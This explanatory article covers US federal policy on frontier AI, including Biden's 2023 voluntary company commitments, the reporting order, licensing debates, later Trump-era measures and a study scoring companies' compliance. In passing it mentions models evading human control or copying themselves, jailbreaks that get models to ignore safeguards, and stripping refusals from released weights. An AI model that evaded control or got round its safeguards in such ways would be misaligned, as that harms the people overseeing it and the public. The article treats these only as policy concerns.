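# US Federal Policy on Frontier AI under Biden: Voluntary Commitments, Proposed Licensing, and What Followed

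## Frontier models and the federal government's means of influencing them

US federal policy on frontier AI consists of the pledges, orders, rules and proposed laws through which the national government has tried to manage the risks of the most capable AI models. It took shape in 2023 under President Joe Biden. His administration collected safety promises from the leading companies, ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and arranged for government scientists to test some models before release. Senators, company executives and researchers also debated a stronger measure that would require companies to get a federal license before building or releasing such a model. Congress never enacted such a requirement. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. But by December 2026 his administration had set up its own voluntary testing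 framework, briefly required export licenses for two models, and obtained a new round of company promises.

### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best existing models, and a frontier lab is a company that builds one. Familiar examples of frontier models are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The standard rises as the technology improves, so a model at the frontier in 2023 was ordinary by 2026.

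Some definitions of a frontier model include danger as well as capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines frontier models as highly capable "foundation models" (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could severely threaten public safety. A model might do so by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, for instance, or by evading human control. The definition uses "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes apply before anyone knows what a model can do. It excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones such as a program that searches for toxic molecules. It is also too imprecise for a regulation, as the paper acknowledges. The government has since written its own terms. Biden's order used "dual-use foundation model"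 for a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A 2026 order of Trump's used "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

Developers build these models in stages. They first train a neural network on enormous quantities of text, code and other data, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it becomes good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further on examples and graded attempts, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and, if the training works, refuses dangerous ones. Finally, they test the model and decide how to release it. They can keep it on their own servers and sell access through a chatbot or a programming interface (an API), or publish it for anyone to download.

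A model's weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. A lab that sells access through an API can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once the weights have been published online or stolen, and anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing requests. A government that wants to influence a release therefore has to act before the weights leave the lab's control.

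Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for a standard design puts it at six operations for each weight and each piece of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text pieces

If an invented company, Larkfield, trains a model called Heron with one trillion weights (10^12) on 20 trillion pieces of text (2 × 10^13), the run takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the 10^26 at which Biden's reporting duty began. A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, is practical because Larkfield can calculate Heron's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet say what the model will be able to do. It is also practical because few companies can afford a run of that size.

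Training compute is a rough proxy for capability. Anderljung and colleagues proposed it only as an initial way to pick out models for scrutiny, since better data and algorithms also raise capability. Developers have since made significant gains by letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps while answering, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a count of training operations does not include that additional computing power.

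Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously to find its weaknesses. Larkfield's red team might disguise a request for a nerve agent recipe in a hundred different ways, or test whether Heron can break into a copy of a hospital's network. A successful attack proves that a danger exists, but testers may fail to find one only because they ran out of time or ideas. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers therefore could not confidently rule out that their new models would help novices develop weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards.

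### The bodies involved

The White House issues executive orders and negotiates pledges with companies. Congress passes statutes and controls the money that agencies spend. The Department of Commerce houses most of the offices that deal with frontier models day to day. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards and measurement methods, but has almost no power to compel anyone. NIST also houses the unit that tests models. The Biden administration founded this unit as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce, runs export controls and was to collect the training reports under Biden's order. Outside Commerce, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive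 business practices.

### Pledge, order, rule and statute

These bodies have four main legal means of influencing a lab, and they differ most in whom they bind and how long they last.

| Instrument | Who can create it | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | How a successor can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge (voluntary commitment) | A company, usually at the government's request | Nobody, in law | Customers, press and public; the FTC if a broken promise deceived consumers | By ignoring it |
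| Executive order | The president, using a power from the Constitution or a statute | Federal agencies; companies only where a statute allows | The president, through the agencies | By signing a new order |
| Agency rule | An agency to which Congress has given the power | Everyone the rule covers | The agency and the courts | By a new rulemaking, usually with public comment |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Everyone the statute covers | Agencies, prosecutors and courts | By persuading Congress to pass another statute |

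A pledge is quick because it needs no legal authority. The Biden administration announced the first ones in July 2023, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented them as a step toward an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Commentators disagree about how much such pledges can achieve on their own. Mingyan (Iris) Liu of the Federation of American Scientists, in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), credits voluntary frameworks with speed and flexibility but notes that they carry no legally enforceable penalties. A Just Security essay, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), argues that firms join for reasons of their own, and that a company that helps the White House decide who gets early access to new models may gain a lasting advantage over competitors. On that view, a voluntary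 scheme can change the market considerably without penalties.

*Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress by an attorney at the Congressional Research Service, explains that an executive order has the force of law only if it draws on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. As head of the executive branch, the president can tell NIST to write testing guidelines, but needs a statute to make Larkfield hand over its test results. Biden's reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defense.

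The same limit applies to licensing. A clause in Trump's June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that the order's section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory license, preclearance or permit. According to the Just Security essay, the president could not lawfully have created one there anyway, because the order invoked no specific statute, and courts would probably have stopped an attempt quickly. Export controls, by contrast, rest on statutes that carry civil and criminal penalties. The clause does not affect them, because it covers only its own section and the order elsewhere preserves the agencies' existing legal powers.

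Executive orders remain in force when a president leaves office, but the next president can revoke them immediately and without consulting anyone. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by President George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can stop the cycle by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a series of sanctions on Russia. It did not do so for Biden's AI order, which lasted less than fifteen months.

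An agency rule takes longer to make and longer to remove. The agency must usually publish a proposal that names its legal authority, take public comments (typically for at least 30 days), consider them, and publish a final version with its reasons. The final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later. The White House budget office reviews significant rules during this process. A final rule, like a statute, is "binding upon all persons, and on the courts", according to a 1987 appeals court decision quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. A proposed rule binds nobody, and a new administration can leave it unfinished.

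An agency must generally repeal a finished rule through the same procedure it used to issue it, as the Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), which the *EELP Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law program cites. A rule can be undone faster if a court strikes it down as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers, or if Congress overturns it through a fast-track resolution. An agency can also move faster by skipping public comment for "good cause", sometimes by issuing an interim final rule, which the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* describes as taking comments afterward. Military and foreign affairs matters are also exempt from the comment procedure. This exemption matters more in AI policy than in most fields because much of the government's interest in frontier models concerns national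 security.

A statute is the hardest of the four to pass and to repeal, but it has powers the others lack, such as creating a new regulator, setting penalties or overriding state law. Even without a new AI statute, the president and the agencies can use existing ones, and much of the legal argument since 2023 has been about how far laws written for steel, weapons and consumer fraud apply to a trained model.

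### The scale from promise to license

Interventions also differ in how much of a lab's decision the government takes over. Five steps cover nearly everything officials have tried or proposed: a promise, a report, a test by agreement, a legal duty of care, and a license. Suppose Larkfield has finished training Heron, and its own red team has found that the model can break into hospital networks.

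Larkfield has publicly promised to red-team its models before release and guard their weights. It has now done the red-teaming and can decide for itself what to do about the hospitals. If it had skipped the tests, it would have faced embarrassment and perhaps questions from the FTC.

Under a reporting requirement, Larkfield must tell the government that it trained Heron, how it protects the weights, and what the red team found. Hiding the hospital result would be illegal, but Larkfield could legally release Heron the day after reporting it.

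**Test by agreement.** Larkfield gives government testers access to Heron before release under a contract or a voluntary framework. The testers may find attacks that the company missed, and may know from classified information what real attackers can already do. Larkfield listens to their findings but decides for itself what to do, and it could have declined to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusal by major developers among the possible gaps in the 2026 framework, and notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements did not include every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests.

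**Duty of care.** A statute requires Larkfield to take reasonable care to prevent Heron from causing severe harm. Larkfield still doesn't need permission to release Heron, but if criminals use it to shut down a hospital, a court can decide whether a careful developer would have released it knowing what the red team knew. If not, the court can order Larkfield to pay damages. State negligence law already imposes a general duty of this sort, but a statute would specify which precautions count and who may sue.

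Under a licensing requirement, Larkfield must apply for permission and cannot release Heron until the regulator grants it. The regulator can refuse, attach conditions, or withdraw permission later.

The first four steps leave the decision to release a model with the company, and only a license moves it to the government. The steps are not ordered by legal force. The law requires a company to file a compulsory report but not to agree to a test, even though the test lets officials see much more of the model. The same step can also rest on different legal instruments, since a reporting duty can come from a rule or a statute, and a license can come from an old statute that never mentions AI. Officials can also press a company so hard to cooperate "voluntarily" that it waits for their approval as if it needed a license, which critics call de facto licensing.

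Anderljung and colleagues considered much of this range in 2023. They called industry self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. They wanted regulators to have information about training and a way to enforce standards, possibly by requiring licenses to release frontier models and perhaps to develop them. They were less sure how to design such regulation, and warned against stifling innovation and against moving too slowly.

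### Timeline

- **November 30, 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **May 16, 2023:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a federal licensing agency for the most capable models at a Senate hearing.
- **July 21, 2023:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included the duty to report large training runs.
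- **August 29, 2024:** AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release.
- **January 20, 2025:** Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before the developer shares it with other "trusted partners".
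- **By July 9, 2026:** The administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service noted on that date.
- **September 29, 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.
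- **December 3, 2026:** The signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

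## What the companies promised the White House in 2023

The Biden administration began with pledges from companies. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies agreed to eight commitments on testing, security and openness about their models. The two versions of the commitments, from July and September 2023, cover different models.

### From four companies to sixteen

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. According to the White House readout (2023), they discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate the systems' safety, and how to protect them from attackers. Biden dropped by and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" (Associated Press, *Biden, Harris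 meet with CEOs about AI risks*).

The readout lists no promises and records only that the executives would keep talking to the administration. But Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, later traced the pledges to this meeting. In a Washington AI Network podcast interview (June 2024), he recalled that the White House had invited the executives to discuss the need for voluntary commitments, then worked with them on the content until July. Officials also held a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity threats at the companies' request. On June 9, 2023, Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, confirmed that commitments were being prepared. The administration chose the voluntary route partly because it feared that regulation would come too slowly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023). The administration also consulted twenty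 foreign governments.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made their commitments at the White House on July 21. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered this a meaningful development. He wrote in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2023), a set of staff comments on the announcement, that the seven included most of the organizations with the expertise and supercomputers to build a frontier model. The economist Robert Seamans observed in *Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House* that Apple and Elon Musk's xAI were notably absent.

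Eight more companies joined on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. This group was more mixed than the first. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that some signatories largely did not develop models, so a promise to guard model weights was an odd fit for them. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, the month after it announced its Apple Intelligence features, but xAI never joined.

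### Which models the promises covered

Both versions limit which models are covered when a commitment mentions particular models. The July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, applies those commitments only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. In the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a model only has to be more powerful than the most advanced one the same company has produced.

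Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, finishes a model called Wren in October 2023. Wren is exactly as capable as GPT-4, the best model then on the market, and much better than anything Larkfield has built before. The July text does not cover Wren, because it applies only to models more powerful than the frontier, and Wren only equals it. Under that text, Larkfield could release Wren without outside testing or a public report and break no promise. The September text covers Wren because it is Larkfield's most capable model.

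| Model | July text | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Equals GPT-4 and is its maker's best | Out of scope | In scope |
| Weaker than GPT-4 but its maker's best | Out of scope | In scope |
| Stronger than every released model and its maker's best | In scope | In scope |
| Stronger than every released model, but weaker than one its maker keeps in-house | In scope | Out of scope, on a literal reading |
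| A cheaper, weaker version of a model its maker already sells | Out of scope | Out of scope |

For a company trying to catch up with the leaders, the September text is therefore much broader. The fourth row is an exception because the September clause compares a new model with the best its maker has "produced", released or not. A lab that trains a very strong model, keeps it in-house and sells a smaller version could argue that the clause doesn't cover the smaller one.

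Neither version gives a benchmark, compute threshold or other way to measure whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another, so two companies could disagree about a model that is better at programming and worse at medicine. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to the day of the pledge or the day of a model's release. If it means the day of the pledge, the July text would eventually cover almost every new flagship model, since the models of mid-2023 soon fell behind. If it means the day of release, a company that only ever matches the leader would never be covered.

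The September text covered a wider range of models but softened some of the promises. It acknowledges that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role in developing AI. Companies need to test for the listed dangers only where these are relevant to a model's abilities and use. Red-teaming and information sharing are also subject to privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations", so a company could cite a contract with a customer as a reason to withhold a discovery, which the July text did not expressly allow.

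The White House's September announcement presented this text as the promise of the eight new companies and did not mention moving the first seven to it. When Apple joined, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) did not specify which version Apple had accepted.

### The eight commitments

The scope clause restricts five of the eight commitments: those on red-teaming, model weights, outside reports of flaws, watermarking and public reporting. The other three mention no particular models. Few of the eight set a clear standard for deciding whether a company has kept its word. Wang and colleagues found no criteria in the text that they could clearly judge as met or unmet, so they had to turn the commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions before scoring the companies.

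**1. Red-teaming.** The companies promised a testing program, drawing on independent experts, for every major public release of a model in scope. They would pay significant attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- hacking
- what a model can do when connected to tools or physical systems
- whether it can copy itself
- societal harms such as bias

The list is fairly specific, but companies could choose their own tests. The law firm WilmerHale noted the lack of a common set of tests or benchmarks in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). A larger gap is that the commitments do not explain how red-team findings should affect the decision to release, as Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. The commitments also leave unclear whether outside experts must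 see the final model or only an earlier version. Larkfield could disclose that Heron can break into hospital networks, release it anyway and still keep this promise. Larkfield would clearly break the promise by releasing a major model in scope with no outside testing, or by ignoring one of the five areas (under the September text, one that was relevant to the model). The promise concerns public releases, so it would not cover a model that Larkfield used only internally.

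**2. Sharing information.** The heading commits companies only to "work toward" sharing information about dangers and attempts to get around safeguards. The companies do firmly promise to establish or join a forum for developing common safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the July announcement, as Ee and O'Brien noted, and Amazon and Meta joined later. A company that joined a forum but shared nothing probably would not break the promise, because the text says only that the forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information. Mustafa Suleyman, then the chief executive of Inflection, described a stronger commitment after the July meeting, saying in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) that the companies would share with other developers the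 methods their red teams used to break models.

**3. Protecting model weights.** Companies promised to treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as core intellectual property. They would limit access to employees who need it for their jobs, run a program to detect insider threats, and store the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The first two promises are concrete. A lab that let its whole staff copy the weights, for example, would break the first. But the insider program only has to match the protection a company already gives its most valuable secrets, so a company with poor security overall could comply with a poor program. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a violation unless the weights leaked.

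This commitment protects weights against theft but does not restrict companies from publishing them. The White House's July fact sheet included a broader line, that companies should release weights only when they intend to and have considered the security risks. In CNAS's comments, its executive vice president, Paul Scharre, called that line "a gaping hole". Meta had just published the weights of its Llama 2 models, and a version without safeguards appeared online within a day. The seven companies disagreed about publishing weights, which is probably why the text does not address it.

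**4. Rewarding outsiders who find flaws.** Companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who responsibly report weaknesses in systems within scope, or to add these systems to their existing bug bounty programs. This is easy to check, since such programs only work if the public knows about them. A company would break the promise by leaving a new flagship model out of all of them, but could keep it while offering tiny rewards or failing to fix what people reported.

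**5. Marking AI-generated images and sound.** The companies promised to develop watermarks (signals embedded in the content), provenance data (a record of where the content came from), or both. The mark should identify the service or model used. They also promised tools to let people check whether an image or recording came from their systems.

The watermarking commitment is more precise than most of the others, but it has several exceptions, including text and the default voices of AI assistants. Caleb Withers of CNAS called the omission of text a missed opportunity, since the most powerful systems mainly produced text, though he added that determined users can generally defeat watermarks by editing or paraphrasing. The commitment's weakest part is its timing. The duty to mark content applies only to systems introduced after a company has developed its watermarking system, and there is no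 deadline for developing one, so a company that worked on watermarks indefinitely could argue that the duty had never begun. The clearest breach would be to finish a watermarking system and then release a new image generator within scope without using it.

**6. Public reports.** Companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, covering safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Of the eight commitments, this one gives outsiders the most to check. Wang and colleagues drew seven of their thirty questions from it, more than from any other commitment. Releasing a model in scope without a report, or with a report that omitted one of the four subjects, would clearly violate the commitment. But companies could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if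 publishing them would be irresponsible, and as WilmerHale pointed out, the commitment doesn't specify how detailed the reports must be. It also sets no deadline, so a report published months after the model's release would arguably comply.

**7. Research on societal risks.** Companies committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. They promised no budget, staff numbers or research results, so only an extreme step, such as ending all safety research, would clearly break this promise.

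**8. AI for society's greatest challenges.** Companies agreed to support developing frontier systems that could help with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyberattacks. They also agreed to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand AI. Almost any company could meet this commitment with a few research partnerships and a training course. It is the only one of the eight that commits companies to building more frontier AI, which they already planned to do.

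### A bridge to regulation

In both versions, companies "intend" their commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...". The clause sets no expiry date and does not tie the commitments to a particular president, so they did not lapse when Trump revoked Biden's executive order in 2025. But an intention is weaker than a promise, and the clause does not specify whose regulations count. A company might argue that a state law or the European Union's AI Act had replaced some of its commitments, or that only a federal rule could do so. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, a commentary from the think tank New America, Morar and Trivedi (2023) found the clause understandable but warned that American legislation might take a long time.

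The clause matched the administration's own account of what the pledges were for. The introduction to the July text describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September the White House called them an "important bridge to government action". According to the White House transcript of the July event, Biden told the executives that their commitments were real and concrete, and that managing the risks would require new laws, regulations and oversight. Zients told Axios (2023) that the government needed legislation to hire experts, to gain authority over the companies, and "to hardwire these actions so that they're enduring".

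### Reactions at the time

People disagreed in 2023 about whether the pledges would help or get in the way, but hardly anyone argued that they were enough by themselves, not even the officials who had negotiated them.

Critics mostly objected to the lack of monitoring. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that there seemed to be no benchmarks for judging whether companies had met their pledges, and that the White House could not give a timeline for self-reporting or outside checks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made the same complaint in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) and wanted enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators. Zients promised to use every lever of the federal government to enforce the commitments, but NPR's *The White House and big tech companies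 release commitments on managing AI* (2023) found no exact outline of how the White House could do so. The only outside test it cited was a public event at the DEF CON hacking convention that August, where some of the companies would let participants probe their systems.

The text supports this criticism, since no clause requires a company to report whether it has kept the eight promises or appoints anyone to check. Fist welcomed the commitments but also wanted a way for companies to prove they had met them, particularly on security, where a measure can exist on paper and still be too weak. The commitments also lacked deadlines, and Morar and Trivedi argued that without them, companies had little reason to put public transparency ahead of their next product.

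Another complaint was that the companies had promised what they were already doing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023), the package formalized and expanded some measures already under way at major AI firms, and required them to report risks but not to eliminate them. The complaint is fair for several of the commitments. Many companies already did red-teaming, and they had an obvious commercial reason to guard weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. The complaint applies less to the promise to share safety information with direct competitors. Promising to continue an existing practice can also have some value if competition might otherwise tempt a company to drop it, although a pledge without penalties does little to prevent that. In the Associated Press' *White House science adviser says new safeguards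 against A.I. risks* (2023), Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, acknowledged that even with good intentions, the realities of the market limit how far individual companies can go.

Some objected to who had taken part in the talks. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Associated Press that a "closed-door deliberation with corporate actors" was not enough. She argued that a wider public debate would raise issues that companies would almost certainly never volunteer to address because of the effect on their business models. The commitments leave out copyright, disclosure of training data, competition and AI's effect on jobs. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that established firms could shape such arrangements to benefit themselves while newcomers had no say.

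Axios also suggested that the pledges could become an excuse to delay tougher legislation. A White House official replied that the pledges did not remove the need for legislation and that the administration was in touch with Congress. Neither side could show in 2023 whether the pledges would delay it.

The best argument for the pledges was speed. The administration published the text eleven weeks after the May meeting, while Congress had only draft bills. Zients said the government had learned from social media that it had to "move fast" and could not chase the technology. Suleyman said the companies were fierce competitors and would not have come together under other circumstances.

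Supporters also valued the text as a first draft of later rules. In VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*, Paul Barrett of New York University praised the principle that companies should test models thoroughly before release instead of waiting for problems to appear in public use. He too wanted Congress to follow with legislation. WilmerHale said the commitments were broadly worded and had no enforcement mechanism, but called them the administration's most serious step yet toward a regulatory structure for AI.

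The October 2023 executive order built on these pledges, as Buchanan explained to the Washington AI Network. The companies had pledged to publish reports. The order also required them to give the government much more detailed results of their safety tests.

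## Whether the companies kept their 2023 promises

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from outsiders reviewing what the companies chose to publish. The most thorough check found public evidence for about half of what the sixteen companies promised. The leading labs did much better than the rest, and nearly every company disclosed little or nothing about how it protects its model weights. It is much harder to establish how often the companies broke their promises.

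### How the study scored sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues, a team from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, took their thirty indicators from the wording of the commitments. For example, the red-teaming promise became three indicators: whether the company tests its models internally, whether it brings in outside experts, and whether the tests cover every listed risk. A company scored one point on an indicator if public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Rating sixteen companies on thirty indicators produced 480 scores.

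The team used only material that the companies had published by December 31, 2024, such as technical reports, usage policies and blog posts. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool, and left out leaks and press reports so that each company controlled its own score. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

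The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). No other company scored above 53%. Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average | What moved the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% | Companies whose models make no images or sound got full marks automatically |
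| Public reports | 7 | 64% | All sixteen described what their models can do; five published evaluations of severe risks |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | All sixteen belonged to a consortium run by AISI; only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
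| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every listed risk |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | The higher figure includes three automatic points for Palantir |

The paper scores weight security on three indicators: whether a company keeps its weights in a secure environment, runs a program to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Of the 48 points available across sixteen companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and Amazon and Google one each, for a total of eight, or 17%. The other eleven companies earned none. The abstract uses this count, but the detailed tables also give Palantir all three points by default because it does not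 develop frontier models. That raises the total to 11 of 48 (23%) and leaves ten companies at zero. The lower figure better reflects what companies disclosed, since Palantir's points are not based on any security measure.

Similar choices affect other averages. Nine companies got full marks on watermarking because their flagship models produce only text. The seven whose models make images or sound still averaged more than 80%, so companies seem to have mostly kept this promise. The exception was Apple, which had announced a plan to label its images but had not shown that it was doing so.

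The score for rewarding outsiders is probably too low. Companies promised to set up a new bounty program *or* add their AI systems to an existing one, but the study gives a separate point for each. Google fulfilled the promise by extending its existing program to generative AI, yet it received only half the points. If doing either counted as full compliance, the average score would rise from 34% to 50%.

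### What a zero means, and what a point means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a promise. Wang and colleagues say a company could have kept a promise without telling anyone, since only the commitment on public reports required publication. A zero on that commitment comes close to showing a breach. The commitment called for every report on a significant new model to include the results of adversarial testing. Five companies published such results, but Amazon and Google described their red-teaming and left the results out.

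A zero on weight security is much weaker evidence of a broken promise. A detailed account of who can reach the weights, and how, would help a thief, and according to the study, complete openness could undermine the security it describes. Still, at least one company earned each of the three points, so some disclosure is evidently possible. Meta is harder to judge because it published the weights of Llama 3.3 for anyone to download, and the promise to guard unreleased weights applied to that model only until its release.

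The study also scores each company's flagship model even where a promise may not have applied to it. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. Amazon, which signed that text, could argue that its Nova models never passed the frontier and that the pledge therefore didn't require it to red-team them.

Some points were easy to earn. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for outside red-teaming by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge at DEF CON in August 2023. The pledge asks for outside experts at every major release, but Cohere and Stability AI released the flagship models under review in 2024, after the event. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although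 encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse material.

The commitments were so vague that even people who had studied them closely found them hard to score. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 76%, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The percentages are therefore rough. A 50-point gap between two companies is meaningful, but a difference of five points may reflect a judgment about a single web page.

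The study cannot show what the pledges changed, because it has no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that never signed. OpenAI, for example, might have scored 83% without signing. The study therefore cannot test the suspicion, voiced in *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* and elsewhere in 2023, that the companies had promised little new. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment and whether they changed anything because of it. They also recommend more precise wording and promises tailored to each company's role. The 2026 White House accord took a different approach to verification, using outside auditors.

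### Why the leading labs scored higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged about 43%.

The scoring itself explains a small part of the first gap. Membership in the forum counts as evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators, so members get two points just for belonging. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and the other companies would still be about 30 percentage points.

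Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices fit the commitments better, and this seems right. The White House wrote the text with companies that trained large models, most of which already had red teams and published long technical reports. Salesforce and Palantir mainly sell software to other organizations and had less to report. Extra time seems a weaker explanation, since even the companies that signed in September had fifteen months.

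Inflection signed in July 2023 but never joined the forum. It scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI, so signing early was not enough to earn a high score. But Inflection was also much smaller than the other early signers, and Microsoft hired away its chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024. The scores also don't show that the forum improved anyone's conduct, because Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, seven months before the cutoff, and companies with large safety teams are the most likely to join such a body.

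### What other assessments found

In July 2024, a year after the pledges, Melissa Heikkilä had already asked the first seven signatories for MIT Technology Review what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues, whose own findings largely agree with hers, report that she found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, public reports and rewards for outsiders. The Benton Institute's summary of her article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, described the progress as welcome but with "big caveats".

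Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the same month, relied on outside critics and on questions to the companies. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the labs' safety work, thought that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. He said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the pledge mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor. That is a reasonable test, but Meta had promised to test for self-copying.

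The two assessments conflict over bug bounties. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI failed the commitment because its program excluded problems with its models, and that the programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out important safety problems such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks, and noted that OpenAI had expanded its bounty to cover model issues. Some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the promise, since a program can invite reports about an AI product and still refuse to pay for the failures that worry safety researchers most.

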